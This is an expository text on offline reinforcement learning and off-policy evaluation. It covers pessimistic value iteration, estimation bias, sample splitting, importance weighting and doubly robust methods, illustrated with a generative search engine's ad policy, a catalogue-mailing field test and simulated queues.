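In the example, with 20 rows, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower 95% limit for retention that is 0.27 below the estimate. Even if all 20 test users came back, the limit would be 0.73 and the sponsored paragraph would be worth only 1.61. The pessimistic policy therefore excludes it whatever the test results are. With 100,000 rows for estimating conversion and retention, the same adjustment lowers the value of ad-free answers only from 2.39 to 2.20, so the firm keeps them.

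### The guarantee and its rate

Jin and colleagues prove a bound of the same form as the one above for problems with H periods. It requires no assumption about coverage, and it holds even if the old policy changed over time in response to earlier data. When the log covers the optimal policy and d features describe the problem linearly, the regret after K logged episodes is of order d^(3/2) · H² / √K, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can keep its regret much below the uncertainty along the optimal path in every problem, so pessimism is optimal up to factors of d and H.

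When the number of states S is finite, we can estimate how much data is enough for a given C*. Let w_t(s) be the share of users whom the optimal policy brings to state s in period t. The log has at least about K · w_t(s) / C* rows for the optimal action there, and the allowance is roughly H divided by the square root of that number. Multiplying the allowance by w_t(s) and adding over states gives H · √(C*/K) times the sum of √w_t(s), which is at most √S because the shares add up to 1. Over H periods, the regret is therefore at most of order H² · √(S · C* / K), which falls below ε once K reaches about H⁴ · S · C* / ε².

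The total-variance argument from the previous section saves one factor of H, which gives the H³ · S · C* / ε² episodes mentioned earlier. Each episode has H rows, so this agrees with the minimax limit of H⁴ · S · C* / ε² observations given in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). An earlier method approached that limit only when the log was very large. According to Chen and colleagues, model-based methods now reach the optimal rate even when data are very scarce.

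Suppose there are 20 periods and 100 states, and the firm accepts a regret of 1 out of a possible 20. If ad-free answers are optimal and the old policy gave them 90% of the time, C* is about 8 and the rate gives 6.6 million users. If C* is 2^20, the rate gives 840 billion users. Pessimism removes the damage from badly covered alternatives, but it doesn't add data on the optimal policy.

### When pessimism is no better

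Pessimism has no advantage in some simpler problems. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) studies a single decision among k actions, with a fixed number of logged rows for each action. It compares rules that add a multiple of the uncertainty to each estimate, subtract one, or leave the estimates unchanged. With suitable multiples, all of these rules have the smallest possible worst-case regret up to a factor of about √log(kn), where n is the number of rows.

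The result makes sense when the rare action might be the best one. Suppose the firm has the established format, worth 0.3, and only one experimental format, with 10 logged rows. The pessimistic rule subtracts two standard errors from each estimate and the optimistic rule adds two. The table shows the average loss per answer.

| Rule | Experimental format worth 0.1 | Experimental format worth 0.5 |
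|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| Plug-in | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Optimistic | 0.18 | 0.001 |

The pessimistic rule almost never adopts a bad format, but it fails to adopt a good one 90% of the time. Across these two cases, the plug-in rule has the smallest worst-case loss.

Jin and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they judge regret relative to the uncertainty in the best action's estimated value. In the example with ten bad experimental formats, the best format has a standard error of 0.01. The plug-in rule loses 19 times that standard error, while the pessimistic rule loses about 0.01. By this standard, a method should lose little when the log covers the best action well, and is allowed to lose more when it doesn't.

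The right standard for a firm depends on its old policy. If experts have tuned that policy for years, the best actions are probably common in the log and pessimism is sensible, but if it was arbitrary, the best actions may be rare. Xiao and colleagues point out that favourable benchmark results almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a nearly optimal policy. Such data suits pessimism, but they consider it unrealistic.

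### Less cautious versions

Pessimism can also be stricter than necessary. The allowance in one round of value iteration depends on the lower limits from the previous round, and all the limits must hold at once. Zhu and colleagues note that the standard way to ensure this, dividing the permitted failure probability among the rounds, makes the limits very conservative when there are many rounds.

Their alternative subtracts an allowance only from the estimated payoff. It comes from work on deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, where a device records brain signals every second but measures the patient's slowness of movement only every two minutes, so most rows record the state change but not the payoff. The method requires the rows with payoffs to cover the optimal policy, and all the rows together to cover every policy. A search engine could use it if advertisers reported revenue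 for a small sample of queries, but it wouldn't help with users' long-run behaviour, because the logs don't cover those state changes.

*Selective Uncertainty Propagation in Offline RL* (Krishnamurthy, Gangwani and colleagues, 2023) reduces the allowance for uncertainty where actions have little effect on the next state. For example, when a shopper enters a single product query unrelated to the last one, the recommendation affects only the immediate reward, so uncertainty about later periods should not influence it. When a shopper is exploring, the recommendation can steer later queries, so that uncertainty matters. In the generative engine, most answers change the state slightly or not at all, but one ad-free answer can substantially change later states for a user close to the subscription threshold.

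A model may also be accurate for one policy and wrong for another. *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification* (Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2023) therefore chooses the model and the policy together, so that the model must be accurate only where its policy goes. The method sets a cutoff for how much more often the policy may visit a cell than the log does, and assumes the worst beyond it. The resulting penalty is β · V_max / (1 − β) times the share of visits beyond the cutoff. In the small example, where V_max is 10, a share of 1% lowers the estimated value by 1.9, which is most of a user's value. The method therefore strongly favours policies that stay within the log.

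### Robust planning, nearby policies and shorter horizons

Robust dynamic programming replaces each estimate with a set of plausible values and finds the policy with the best worst-case value. If the worst case can differ from cell to cell, the firm can still use a Bellman equation, taking the least favourable values of m and ρ in their confidence intervals for each format. This resembles pessimistic value iteration, except that the model determines how much each uncertainty lowers the estimated value.

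The main drawback is that the calculation assumes the worst case in every cell at once. With twenty independent errors of equal size, the separate limits add up to √20, or about 4.5, times the limit for their total at the same confidence level. Robust planning also penalizes formats whose benefits the firm has to estimate. In the small example, the firm knows what ads earn, but the case for ad-free answers depends on the conversion rate m. With 1,000 logged ad-free answers, a firm that plans with the lower 95% limit for m chooses ads about 70% of the time and has an expected regret of 0.23, compared with 14% and 0.045 for the plug-in method. This caution would reduce regret if ad-free answers were really the worse choice.

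Staying close to the logging policy limits the coverage problem. If the old policy gave ad-free answers half the time and the new one does so 60% of the time, no run of twenty answers becomes more than (0.6/0.5)^20 = 38 times as likely. With a complete switch to ad-free answers, a run could become about a million times as likely. But by staying close, the firm gives up most of the improvement. In the small example, moving from 50% to 60% raises a user's value from 2.256 to 2.287, which is 22% of the gain from a complete switch. This approach suits a firm that can repeatedly update its policy and collect new data.

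A smaller discount factor reduces the weight on distant states, which the log usually covers worst. At β = 0.95, a payoff twenty periods away counts for 36% of its size, and at 0.8 it counts for 1%. Nan Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that a shorter planning horizon can produce a better policy when the model is inaccurate, even if the decision maker cares about the longer one.

But Zhang and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the long-run benefits of ad-free answers, that shortening the horizon by lowering β moves the optimal policy towards ads. In the small example, planning with β = 0.94 instead of 0.95 makes the firm show ads to everyone and lose 0.325 per user. The change has the same effect as assuming that every user, including subscribers, has an extra 1% chance of leaving each period. Pessimistic value iteration would lower its value estimates only where the log leaves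 retention uncertain.

### Collecting new data where the choice is uncertain

All these corrections use only the existing log. The firm can add the missing rows through new randomization, but it needs to do so only where the confidence bound on the action gap leaves it unclear which format is better.

With only 20 rows on the sponsored paragraph, the pessimistic policy will never adopt it. If 90% of users came back after seeing it, each user would be worth 3.45, and the firm would lose 1.05 per user by not adopting it. A test on 400 answers would then lead to adoption about 95% of the time. If the true rate is 70%, the test costs 0.30 per answer, or about 120 in total. Even if the firm thinks there is only a 1% chance that the rate is 90%, the expected gain from the test covers that cost with about 12,000 future users.

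Tests of single answers don't show what happens after many such answers in a row. To measure that, the firm should randomize by user and keep each test user on the new policy throughout. If 1,000 new users get only ad-free answers and 90% return each period, about 135 of them will receive twenty. If the firm instead flipped a coin for every query, it would need about a billion new users to get 135 whose first twenty answers were all ad-free. Randomizing by user also lets the firm observe the states that the new policy creates without guessing them in advance.

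Safety rules set on old data also need adjusting when the policy changes. Si and Wei (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, study recommenders that discard items scoring above a threshold, where lower scores are better. Discarding items changes which states users reach, so a threshold that suits the old policy may fail under a new one. A miss occurs when the threshold excludes every item in a target set. Their method loosens the threshold after each miss and otherwise tightens it slightly. With scores and thresholds in a range of width 1 and a step of 0.05, the miss rate over 1,000 decisions is within about two percentage points of the intended rate, even if the policy keeps changing. The target set stands in for the best items, which are unknown, so the rule controls losses only as well as that set represents them.

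## Estimating what the learned policy is worth

A firm that can't yet test a new policy has to forecast from its logs what the policy would earn. The plug-in method solves the estimated model, which gives both a policy and an estimate of its value, V̂. This estimate is an unreliable forecast and tends to be too high.

Suppose the estimate of the conversion probability m in the small example is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.07. The true value is 0.06, so the estimate is right on average.

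| Estimate m̂ | Choice | Forecast V̂ | What the chosen policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Ads | 2.069 | 2.069 |
| 0.07 | Ad-free | 2.758 | 2.394 |
| Average | | 2.41 | 2.23 |

The average forecast is 0.18 above what the chosen policy earns, and all of this excess comes from the second row. The forecast depends on m̂ only when m̂ is too high, because the firm shows ads when m̂ is too low, and the value of ads doesn't depend on m.

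The forecast's accuracy depends on what it is meant to estimate. At 2.41, it is close to the optimal policy's value of 2.39. It overstates the learned policy's value by more, because that policy falls short of the optimum by an average regret of 0.16. The firm may care most about a third quantity, the improvement over the logging policy, which determines whether switching is worthwhile.

### Two sources of bias

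A policy's estimated value can be biased even if the firm fixes the policy in advance, because value is a nonlinear function of the transition probabilities. It is nonlinear because the same error applies again each time the user returns. Always showing ads, for example, is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.95ρ). If the retention estimate is equally likely to be 0.88 or 0.92, the estimated value is 1.829 or 2.381, which average 2.105, above the true 2.069. Errors in m have the opposite effect on the ad-free policy, whose estimated values of 1.997 and 2.758 average 2.378, slightly below the true 2.394.

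The other source is the choice of policy. The plug-in policy ĝ is the best policy in the estimated model, so V̂ is at least as high as the estimated value of the optimal policy g*. If the estimate for g* is right on average, V̂ is on average at least V. V̂ therefore exceeds the true value of ĝ, on average, by at least the expected regret.

A policy's estimated value can be too high even when none of its actions is a wrong choice. *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of two actions that both have an average reward of zero. The larger of two independent sample averages is, on average, 0.56 standard errors above zero, and with ten such actions the largest is 1.54 standard errors above.

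More data reduces the problem. With 1,000 logged ad-free answers, the average forecast in the small example is still about 2.41, but the chosen policy earns about 2.35.

### Bias and noise in customer data

Mannor and colleagues derive approximations for the bias and variance of a fixed policy's estimated value. They expand the value in powers of the estimation errors and keep the terms up to second order. The variance of the value in state i is approximately

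Σ_j X_ij² · W_j,

where X_ij is the discounted number of visits to state j from state i, and W_j is the sampling variance of the estimated payoff plus discounted next value in state j. An analyst can compute it by putting estimates in place of the unknown quantities. The bias has two parts. One comes from transition errors that multiply each other on repeated visits, and the other from correlation between errors in transitions and errors in payoffs.

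The bias shrinks as 1/n and the standard deviation as 1/√n, so the noise soon outweighs the bias as n grows. For the ad-free policy in the small example, if only m is uncertain, the bias is about −9.3/n and the standard deviation about 9.0/√n. With 1,000 rows, these are −0.009 and 0.29. The error in m̂ shifts the forecast for every user in the same direction, so it doesn't average out over a large customer base as differences in luck between individual users do.

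Mannor and colleagues tested the approximations on records from a catalogue company's women's clothing division. The records held 164 million observations of 1.72 million customers, each observation covering one customer in one mailing period. They sorted customers into 64 states by how recently they had bought, how many items they had bought and the average price. They treated the model fitted to all the data as the truth, then split the observations into 250 samples of about 657,000 and estimated the value of the company's historical mailing policy from each sample.

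At a discount factor of 0.98 per mailing period, the full-sample value was $28.54 per customer. The 250 estimates averaged $28.65, with a standard deviation of $0.97. The 11-cent difference was not statistically significant. However, 95% of the estimates fell between $26.59 and $30.49, a wide range even though each estimate used more than half a million observations. Intervals of two standard deviations around the estimates contained the full-sample value 95.5% of the time. At a discount factor of 0.996, coverage fell to 92%, because the terms that the approximation leaves out matter more at long horizons.

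The bias was much larger when they optimized the policy. With about 1.6 million observations, the forecast was too high by an average of 6.3% of the optimal value of $33.59, or about $2.12. The optimal policy was worth $5.05 more than the historical one, so the bias was about 40% of the largest possible gain. With 20% of the data, the average bias was between 0.4% and 1.8%, depending on the discount factor, and the learned policies fell short of the optimum by 0.4% to 1%.

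This test favoured the formulas for sampling noise because Mannor and colleagues sampled individual observations instead of whole customer histories, which ensured that the data satisfied the Markov assumption. The results support the formulas, but they can't show whether 64 states describe real customers well enough.

### Sample splitting

One remedy for the optimization bias is to learn the policy on one part of the data, the calibration sample, and estimate its value on the rest, the validation sample. An error in the calibration sample that makes a policy look better than it is can still lead to a bad choice, but it no longer inflates the estimate of that policy's value.

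In the small example, suppose the validation estimate of m is also equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.07, independently of the first estimate. The forecast is then 2.069 if the firm has chosen ads and averages 2.378 if it has chosen ad-free answers. The overall average is 2.22, while true earnings average 2.23. The remaining error comes from nonlinearity.

Splitting the log leaves less data for learning the policy. With 2,000 logged ad-free answers, a firm that learned from all of them would have an expected regret of about 0.02 per user. If it learns from half, the expected regret is 0.045. It can learn a final policy from the full log after the evaluation, but the forecast is then for the earlier policy, which differs slightly from the final one and is usually a little worse.

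The validation sample must contain enough rows for the formats and states that the new policy would produce, and its errors must be independent of those in the calibration sample. Outcomes from the same user are correlated, so each user's rows should all go into the same sample. Mannor and colleagues warn that the errors are also not independent if the estimates from both samples rely on the same wrong functional form. Splitting the data doesn't correct for confounding, which affects both samples equally.

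The bias also returns if the firm reuses the validation sample. If it evaluates twenty equally good policies, the errors in the estimates are independent, and it reports the highest estimate, that estimate will be 1.87 standard errors too high on average.

The firm could instead use the whole log and widen the interval to cover every policy it might have chosen. Madhow, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, prove error bounds for values computed in an estimated model. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound for all deterministic policies at once is at least √S times the bound for a policy fixed in advance, where S is the number of states. With 100 states, the firm needs at least a hundred times as much data for the same guarantee, so splitting the sample usually requires much less data.

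Their results also cover logs in which the old policy changed in response to earlier outcomes, as most firms' policies do. The guarantee then depends on the number of rows actually collected, because good expected coverage isn't enough. Madhow and colleagues construct problems with good expected coverage where any estimate is off by more than 0.5 with probability above one quarter.

### Importance weighting

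Importance weighting estimates a policy's value without a model of how users behave. The analyst takes held-out logs and gives more weight to histories that are more likely under the new policy than under the old one. Each decision has a ratio, which is the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the old policy's. The weight for a payoff is the product of these ratios over all decisions up to that payoff.

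The method requires overlap and accurate logging probabilities. If the firm recorded the probability of each format when it made the choice, importance weighting can even correct for confounding. In the confounded log, the old system gave ad-free answers to 20% of project queries and 80% of the others. The weights are therefore 5 and 1.25. Ad-free answers to project queries make up 10% of all rows and convert at a rate of 0.10, and those to other queries make up 40% and convert at 0.02. The weighted conversion rate is

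0.10 × 5 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 1.25 × 0.02 = 0.06,

which is the true value. The firm doesn't need to know which queries belonged to projects. But if it estimates the logging probabilities from the recorded state alone, it gets 0.5 for every query and ends up with 0.036 again.

Importance weighting becomes unreliable over long horizons because the ratios multiply. If the old policy chose by coin flip whether to include ads in each answer and the new one never includes them, after ten answers one remaining user in 1,024 has a weight of 1,024 and everyone else has a weight of zero. The estimate is still right on average, but it depends on a few users.

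Marginal weights avoid this multiplication by comparing how often the two policies visit each state and action, which is the ratio behind the concentrability coefficient. In the small example, a user spends 5.09 discounted periods in the only unsubscribed state under the ad-free policy. Under the coin flip, the user gets an ad-free answer in 2.93 discounted periods there. Each ad-free row, after discounting, therefore gets a weight of 5.09 / 2.93 = 1.74. Marginal weights work only if the state contains everything relevant from the user's history, and the analyst must estimate the visit ratios. If the log has no rows in a state that the new policy reaches, neither kind of weight can make up for the missing data.

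### Combining a model with weights

The doubly robust correction described earlier for average outcomes also works for the value of a learned policy. For each held-out row, the analyst computes the surprise,

payoff + β · V̂(next state) − Q̂(state, action),

where V̂ and Q̂ are now the learned policy's own estimated values. The analyst then weights the surprises by the marginal weights and adds their discounted total to the model's forecast.

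Suppose the firm evaluates the ad-free policy with m̂ = 0.07. The forecast is 2.758, and the average surprise on ad-free rows is −0.0714, because fewer users convert than the model predicts. The surprises add up to −0.364 over the policy's 5.094 discounted periods, so the corrected estimate is 2.394, which equals the true value. If the weights were 10% too large, the estimate would be off by only 0.036.

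If instead the model is correct, the surprises average zero in every state, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. The estimate therefore converges to the truth if either the model or the weights are right. *Batch Policy Learning in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2020) proves this for the long-run average payoff. The proof assumes that the logs include every state and that every action had at least a minimum probability of being chosen. It also assumes that users can move between all states under any policy, which rules out permanent subscription and departure.

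Wei (2026), in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness*, tested the property for discounted payoffs in a simulated problem with six states and two actions. Nominal 95% intervals covered the true value between 92% and 96% of the time when either the model or the weights were correct, or when both were estimated from the data. When both were deliberately wrong, the bias was about −0.61 and no interval contained the true value, even with 1,000 histories.

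Double robustness doesn't remove the bias that comes from selecting a policy by its estimated value. Liao and colleagues choose the policy with the highest doubly robust estimate, and this maximum is too high for the same reason as V̂, so a forecast without this bias still needs separate data. Double robustness also requires the model and the weights to describe the policy being evaluated, so an analyst who uses the optimal action values to evaluate a different policy loses double robustness.

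### When two actions tie

Standard confidence intervals rely on the target being approximately linear in the estimates. The optimal value is not linear where two actions tie, because its slope differs on each side of the tie. In the small example, the formats tie at m = 0.0517. Raising m by 0.001 from there raises the optimal value by 0.04, while lowering m leaves the optimal value unchanged because the firm switches to ads.

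More data doesn't remove the problem. At the tie, V̂ equals 2.069 about half the time and is higher otherwise. Its average error is about 0.4 standard errors of the ad-free policy's estimated value, however large the log is. Lower confidence limits are affected most. If a firm picks the policy with the highest estimate from several tied policies with independent normal errors, it might subtract 1.645 standard errors to get a limit that should be valid 95% of the time. That limit is actually valid 90% of the time with two policies and 60% with ten.

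Wei shows that a tie between optimal policies is harmless if small changes in the data affect all of them in the same way, for instance when they differ only in states that users never reach. Otherwise, there is no standard interval for the optimal value.

One of Wei's solutions is to evaluate policies sequentially. The analyst puts the logged users in random order, then repeatedly learns a policy from the earlier users and computes a doubly robust score for the next user under that policy. This way, no user's data influences the policy scored on that user. Since no learned policy can be worth more than the optimal one, the average score minus 1.645 standard errors is a valid lower limit for the optimal value, even when actions tie.

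An upper limit is valid only if the learned policies' regret is negligible compared with the standard error. Wei therefore assumes the margin condition, which allows exact ties. With exponent α = 1, the largest error in the action values must shrink faster than n^(−1/4). All of Wei's intervals also assume that users' states have the same distribution in every logged period. A log that follows new users of a generative engine would violate this assumption, because their experience and ad exposure build up over time.

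Another solution is to smooth the policy. Instead of always showing the format with the higher estimated value, the firm shows an ad with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−λΔ̂)),

where λ controls how sharply the choice responds to the estimated gap. At a tie, the probability is one half, and a small change in the estimates changes it only slightly. But the firm then sometimes shows the worse format. In the small example, with the true gap of −0.047, λ = 20 puts ads on 28% of queries and loses 0.073 per user. With λ = 100, ads appear on 0.9% of queries and the loss is 0.002.

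*Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) smooths the maximum, for both one-off and sequential treatment decisions. Wei smooths the policy and then computes that policy's value from its Bellman equation. For the bias to be negligible, λ must grow with the number of evaluation users N, and the policy-learning error must shrink faster than 1/λ. With α = 1, that error must be smaller than N^(−3/4). Estimation errors usually shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so evaluating a policy on 10,000 users would require learning it from well over a million other users, ignoring constants. Wei describes these conditions as deliberately restrictive. In simulations with nearly tied actions, smoothing could leave a noticeable bias.

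A firm choosing from a short list can instead estimate the value of only the policy it selected. Wei's third method widens the interval enough to cover all the candidates at once. For ten policies with independent errors, the interval extends 2.80 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. If the candidates are similar, their errors are correlated and the interval can be narrower.

### Improvement over the logging policy

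The logging policy is the easiest to evaluate, because its users' payoffs are already in the log. In the small example, suppose it chose between formats by coin flip, which is worth 2.256 per user. When m̂ is 0.05 or 0.07 with equal probability, the plug-in forecast gain over the coin flip averages 0.16. The firm actually loses 0.187 when it switches to ads and gains 0.138 when it switches to ad-free answers, so the learned policy is on average 0.02 worse than the coin flip. The optimal policy would gain 0.138, but that is only what the firm could achieve with better information.

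To estimate the improvement, the analyst should compute the difference between the two policies' scores for each user and average the differences. Noise that affects both scores cancels, so the interval for the improvement can be much narrower than one found by treating the two estimates as independent. The analyst can therefore sometimes detect an improvement even when the intervals for the two policies' values overlap.

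Wei applied this to Drink Less, an app for reducing alcohol consumption. In a trial with 349 participants, the app chose at random each day between no notification (40% probability), a new one (30%) and a standard one (30%). The payoff was 1 if the participant opened the app in the following hour and 0 otherwise, and future payoffs were discounted by a factor of 0.7 per day. The estimated value was 0.259 for the random policy (95% interval 0.212 to 0.307) and 0.337 for the sequentially learned policies (0.251 to 0.423). These intervals overlap, but the estimated improvement from paired scores was 0.095 (0.024 to 0.167).

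The result applies to the series of policies learned during the evaluation, which may differ from the final policy. Two other procedures, one smoothed and one not, gave improvements of 0.124 and 0.075 with somewhat different mixes of notifications. Many of the estimated action gaps were small, so the data support replacing the random policy but don't identify a single best replacement.

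## What happened when estimated policies were tried

Splitting a log keeps lucky estimates out of a forecast, but both parts record the same period under the same old policy, so any error they share remains. To find such an error, a firm has to run the new policy on real customers. A women's clothing company did this with a catalogue-mailing policy that grew out of Sun's work. *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies* (Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis, 2006) reports the results.

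### From mailing records to a policy

Catalogue companies usually estimate each customer's chance of ordering from the next catalogue and mail the customer a copy if the expected profit covers the mailing cost. This ignores the possibility that a catalogue that brings no order this month may still make a later one more likely.

The company had records of 1.73 million customers' purchases and of its own mailing decisions on 133 dates between 1996 and 2002. Simester and colleagues described each customer by 13 variables, including how recently and how often the customer had bought, the average order size and the season. Two of the variables were sums of past mailings, with weights that fell by 10% or 20% a week.

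Cutting each variable into bands would have left many cells empty, so they built the states as a tree:

1. Estimate what customers were worth under the old policy by regressing the later profits from 100,000 of them on the 13 variables.
2. Among groups with at least 1,000 observations, pick the one with the largest total squared variation in estimated value.
3. Fit a linear regression of value within that group and cut it in two through its centre, with higher predicted values on one side.
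4. Repeat until there are 500 groups.

This produces states whose members are worth similar amounts, but two customers of equal value may still respond differently to a catalogue.

The researchers built 500 states for active customers, who had bought within three years, and another 500 for everyone else. They optimized mailings only for active customers because the company had used outside information for the rest that was missing from the records, which could have confounded the estimates.

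Simester and colleagues estimated payoffs and transition probabilities by averaging the data in each cell, meaning each pair of state and action. Two actions in 500 active states make 1,000 cells, each with up to 1,000 next states. Most of these million transitions can't happen, because a customer's count of past orders never falls. They fitted the model once to about 1.64 million customers, with an average of 82,404 observations per cell. They also fitted it to 100,000 customers, with an average of 4,703 observations per cell and a minimum of 71. They then solved each model by policy iteration, which alternates between valuing a policy and improving it.

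Overlap was uneven across customer groups. The company mailed to 59% of customers on average, but to 93% in some of the most valuable groups and only 9% in some of the least valuable. The variation came from randomized tests and from changes in staff and prediction models over the years.

### What the model promised

The table shows the estimated value per active customer at a monthly interest rate of 3%. The second row corrects for estimation error with the formulas of Mannor and colleagues and a separate validation sample of 100,000 customers.

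| Estimate | Old policy | New policy, 1.64 million customers | New policy, 100,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | $55.82 | $74.14 | $78.31 |
| After correction | $55.25 | $71.16 | $67.76 |

The smaller sample produced the higher forecast and the worse policy. Before correction, its forecast gain over the old policy was $22.49, 80% more than the corrected gain of $12.51. With the larger sample, the forecast gain was only 15% too high.

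The gain also depended on how heavily the company discounted future returns. At a discount rate of 15% a month, the corrected value of the larger sample's policy was 7% above that of the old one. At 0.87% a month, or about 10% a year, it was 77% higher, and the policy mailed to 76% of customers instead of 21%. The company had already tuned its old policy to immediate orders, which it could observe within weeks, so optimizing for those alone could add little.

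### The field test

The test included 60,000 randomly chosen active customers and ran for six months, with 12 mailing dates. Simester and colleagues sorted the customers into three groups of about 20,000 by their value under the old policy, with cutoffs at $24 and $71. Within each group, they randomly assigned customers to the new policy or the old one. Because time was short, they used the new policy estimated from the smaller sample.

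Six months is too short to see most of the benefit of planning ahead, so the comparison adds each customer's estimated value at the end of the test to the profit earned during it. The table gives the difference between the new policy's result and the old policy's, as a percentage of the old policy's result.

| Measure | Low-value | Moderate-value | High-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month profit, forecast | −56 | −2 | 0 |
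| Six-month profit, observed | −96 | 0 | −26 |
| Value at the end, forecast | +22 | +7 | +5 |
| Value at the end, observed | +27 | +14 | −15 |
| Total, forecast | +11 | +5 | +3 |
| Total, observed | +7 | +10 | −16 |

Low-value customers received more catalogues than before, and the extra mailing costs took up almost all the profit from them during the test, but they ended the test in more valuable states. Moderate-value customers also moved to better states, with no loss of profit. In both groups, the total came within five percentage points of the forecast.

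The policy failed with high-value customers. It sent them fewer catalogues, and they bought so much less that the savings on mailing didn't cover the lost sales. The model had forecast that these customers would end the test 5% more valuable, but they ended it 15% less valuable.

Simester and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortage of data. The company had mailed to its best customers more than 85% of the time, so less than 15% of the observations in those customers' states showed what happened without a catalogue. In one state the share was 7%. Nearly all of these observations also came from nine of the 108 mailing dates used for estimation.

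Having only nine mailing dates may matter more than having only 7% of observations unmailed. Customers who weren't mailed on the same date missed the same catalogue in the same season, so their outcomes are correlated. A state of average size in the smaller sample, with 7% of its observations unmailed, has about 660 unmailed observations, or 73 per date. If outcomes on the same date have a correlation of 0.05, those 660 provide about as much information as 140 independent observations. Adding more customers could not raise that number above 9 / 0.05 = 180. The problem couldn't be detected with the validation sample, because it contained different customers but the same nine dates.

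For high-value customers, gross profit, which excludes mailing costs, was at first far lower under the new policy. In the last four weeks it was more than 2% higher, although the company sent these customers 20% fewer catalogues. Simester and colleagues find this promising, but they give no standard error for the comparison, and the policy had also begun to mail more often by then.

A company that switched all its active customers to this policy would probably have lost money. If each customer's total under the old policy was close to their starting value, the new policy lost at least $11 per high-value customer (16% of at least $71) and gained at most $1.70 per low-value customer and $7.10 per moderate-value customer. The groups were about equal in size.

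The gains depend partly on the model. The new policy did not earn more than the old one in any group during the six months. Its whole advantage came from the estimated values of the states customers were in at the end. Those estimates are based on how past customers in the same states behaved, and current customers may behave differently if they have noticed that the company now mails more or less often. Simester and colleagues acknowledge this and say that later profits would be a better measure, but they did not have that data.

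After seeing the results, the company was keen to adopt the method for its less valuable customers but preferred to keep its old policy for the most valuable ones.

Results from another company support the finding for less valuable customers. According to Simester and colleagues, the German catalogue company Rhenania used a long series of randomized mailing tests to estimate how customers responded to different mailing frequencies, then planned several periods ahead. It found that mailing to low-value customers could be profitable even when they were unlikely to order immediately. Gönül and Shi predicted that their policy would raise profits by about 16%, but they calculated this from the purchase histories of 530 customers and did not test the policy in the field.

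### Simulations of the generative engine

Zhang and colleagues tested four ad policies in a simulated market with 500 users, 20 periods and β = 0.95. The dynamic policy solves the Bellman equation. The one-step policy counts only the current payoff and the next period's value. Of the other two, one always shows ads and one never does. All four faced the same users, queries and random draws, which removes much of the noise from the comparison.

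In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues computed the dynamic policy from the simulator's own parameters, without logged data or estimation. The results therefore show how much a firm gains from planning ahead when it already knows how users behave, but they do not test the plug-in method.

Zhang and colleagues then raised and lowered four features of the market, one at a time, to see how the results depend on them. Each of the eight conditions had 300 users and five random seeds. The table gives the average total payoff in four of the conditions.

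| Condition | Dynamic | One-step | Always ads | Always ad-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries more profitable for ads | 3.85 | 3.11 | 1.83 | 2.34 |
| Queries less profitable for ads | 7.22 | 5.03 | 0.82 | 7.04 |
| Ad-free answers expensive | 5.13 | 3.07 | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Ad-free answers cheap | 8.16 | 6.03 | 1.36 | 7.30 |

The dynamic policy came first and constant ads came last in all eight conditions. The one-step policy, which looks a single period ahead, beat constant ad-free answers only where queries were more profitable. It usually did worse because a user typically needs several ad-free answers before subscribing, and the policy doesn't count a subscription that is several answers away.

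Never showing ads produced the most subscribers in every condition, but it wasn't the most profitable policy. When ad-free answers were expensive, it converted 265 of the 300 users, while the dynamic policy converted 196. The dynamic policy still earned 42% more because it gave ad-free answers only 64% of the time.

The simulation favours subscriptions because it credits the firm with all future payments from users who subscribe, but with nothing after period 20 from users who are still unsubscribed. At β = 0.95, the periods after 20 carry 36% of the total weight. If ad earnings continued at the same rate, the payoff from constant ads on profitable queries would rise from 1.83 to about 2.85, which is more than constant ad-free answers earn but less than the dynamic policy earns. Real earnings would decline as users left or tired of ads, so the correction should be smaller. Both competition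 conditions make rivals stronger than in the main simulation, so they don't show what happens when competition weakens.

These payoffs show how much a firm could lose to estimation error before a fixed rule would do better. Where queries are less profitable, the dynamic policy beats constant ad-free answers by 0.18, or 2.5% of its own payoff, so a plug-in policy that lost more than that to estimation error would do worse than never showing ads. Where queries are more profitable, a plug-in policy could lose up to 39% and still beat both fixed rules. In the small example with 1,000 logged answers, the expected regret was 2% of a user's value, which is most of the 2.5% margin but very little of the 39% margin.

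### Simulated queues with estimated policies

Hu and colleagues tested a plug-in method on data from two simulated queues. One represents an emergency department, and the other a customer-support service that sends each request either to a human agent, whose queue holds up to 20 people, or to an AI system with no queue. Ten numbers describe each request. The value of human help varies by request, but for users who are sensitive to delay, it is worse than the AI system when more than seven people are waiting. Long queues also discourage new users from asking for help.

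The logging policy sent requests to a human with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on the request but not on the queue. Hu and colleagues estimated their policy from logs covering 2,000 to 10,000 units of time, in which an agent can serve about one person per unit, and repeated the experiment 100 times for each length. They compared it with three other methods:

- Direct targeting sends a request to a human whenever that helps the current user, and ignores the effect on later users.
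- Fitted Q-iteration estimates action values without a model of the queue.
- Conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method, lowers the values of actions that are rare in the log.

The plug-in policy improved steadily with longer logs and approached the best possible reward per unit of time. Direct targeting and conservative Q-learning did much worse at every log length. Fitted Q-iteration did better than those two and improved with more data, but it still did worse than the plug-in policy, even though Hu and colleagues had used the true system to tune the discount factors of both Q-learning methods.

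The best policy sends fewer requests to humans than direct targeting does, especially when the queue is short. Although a short queue has room, each person admitted for a small benefit makes later users wait, including some who would benefit far more.

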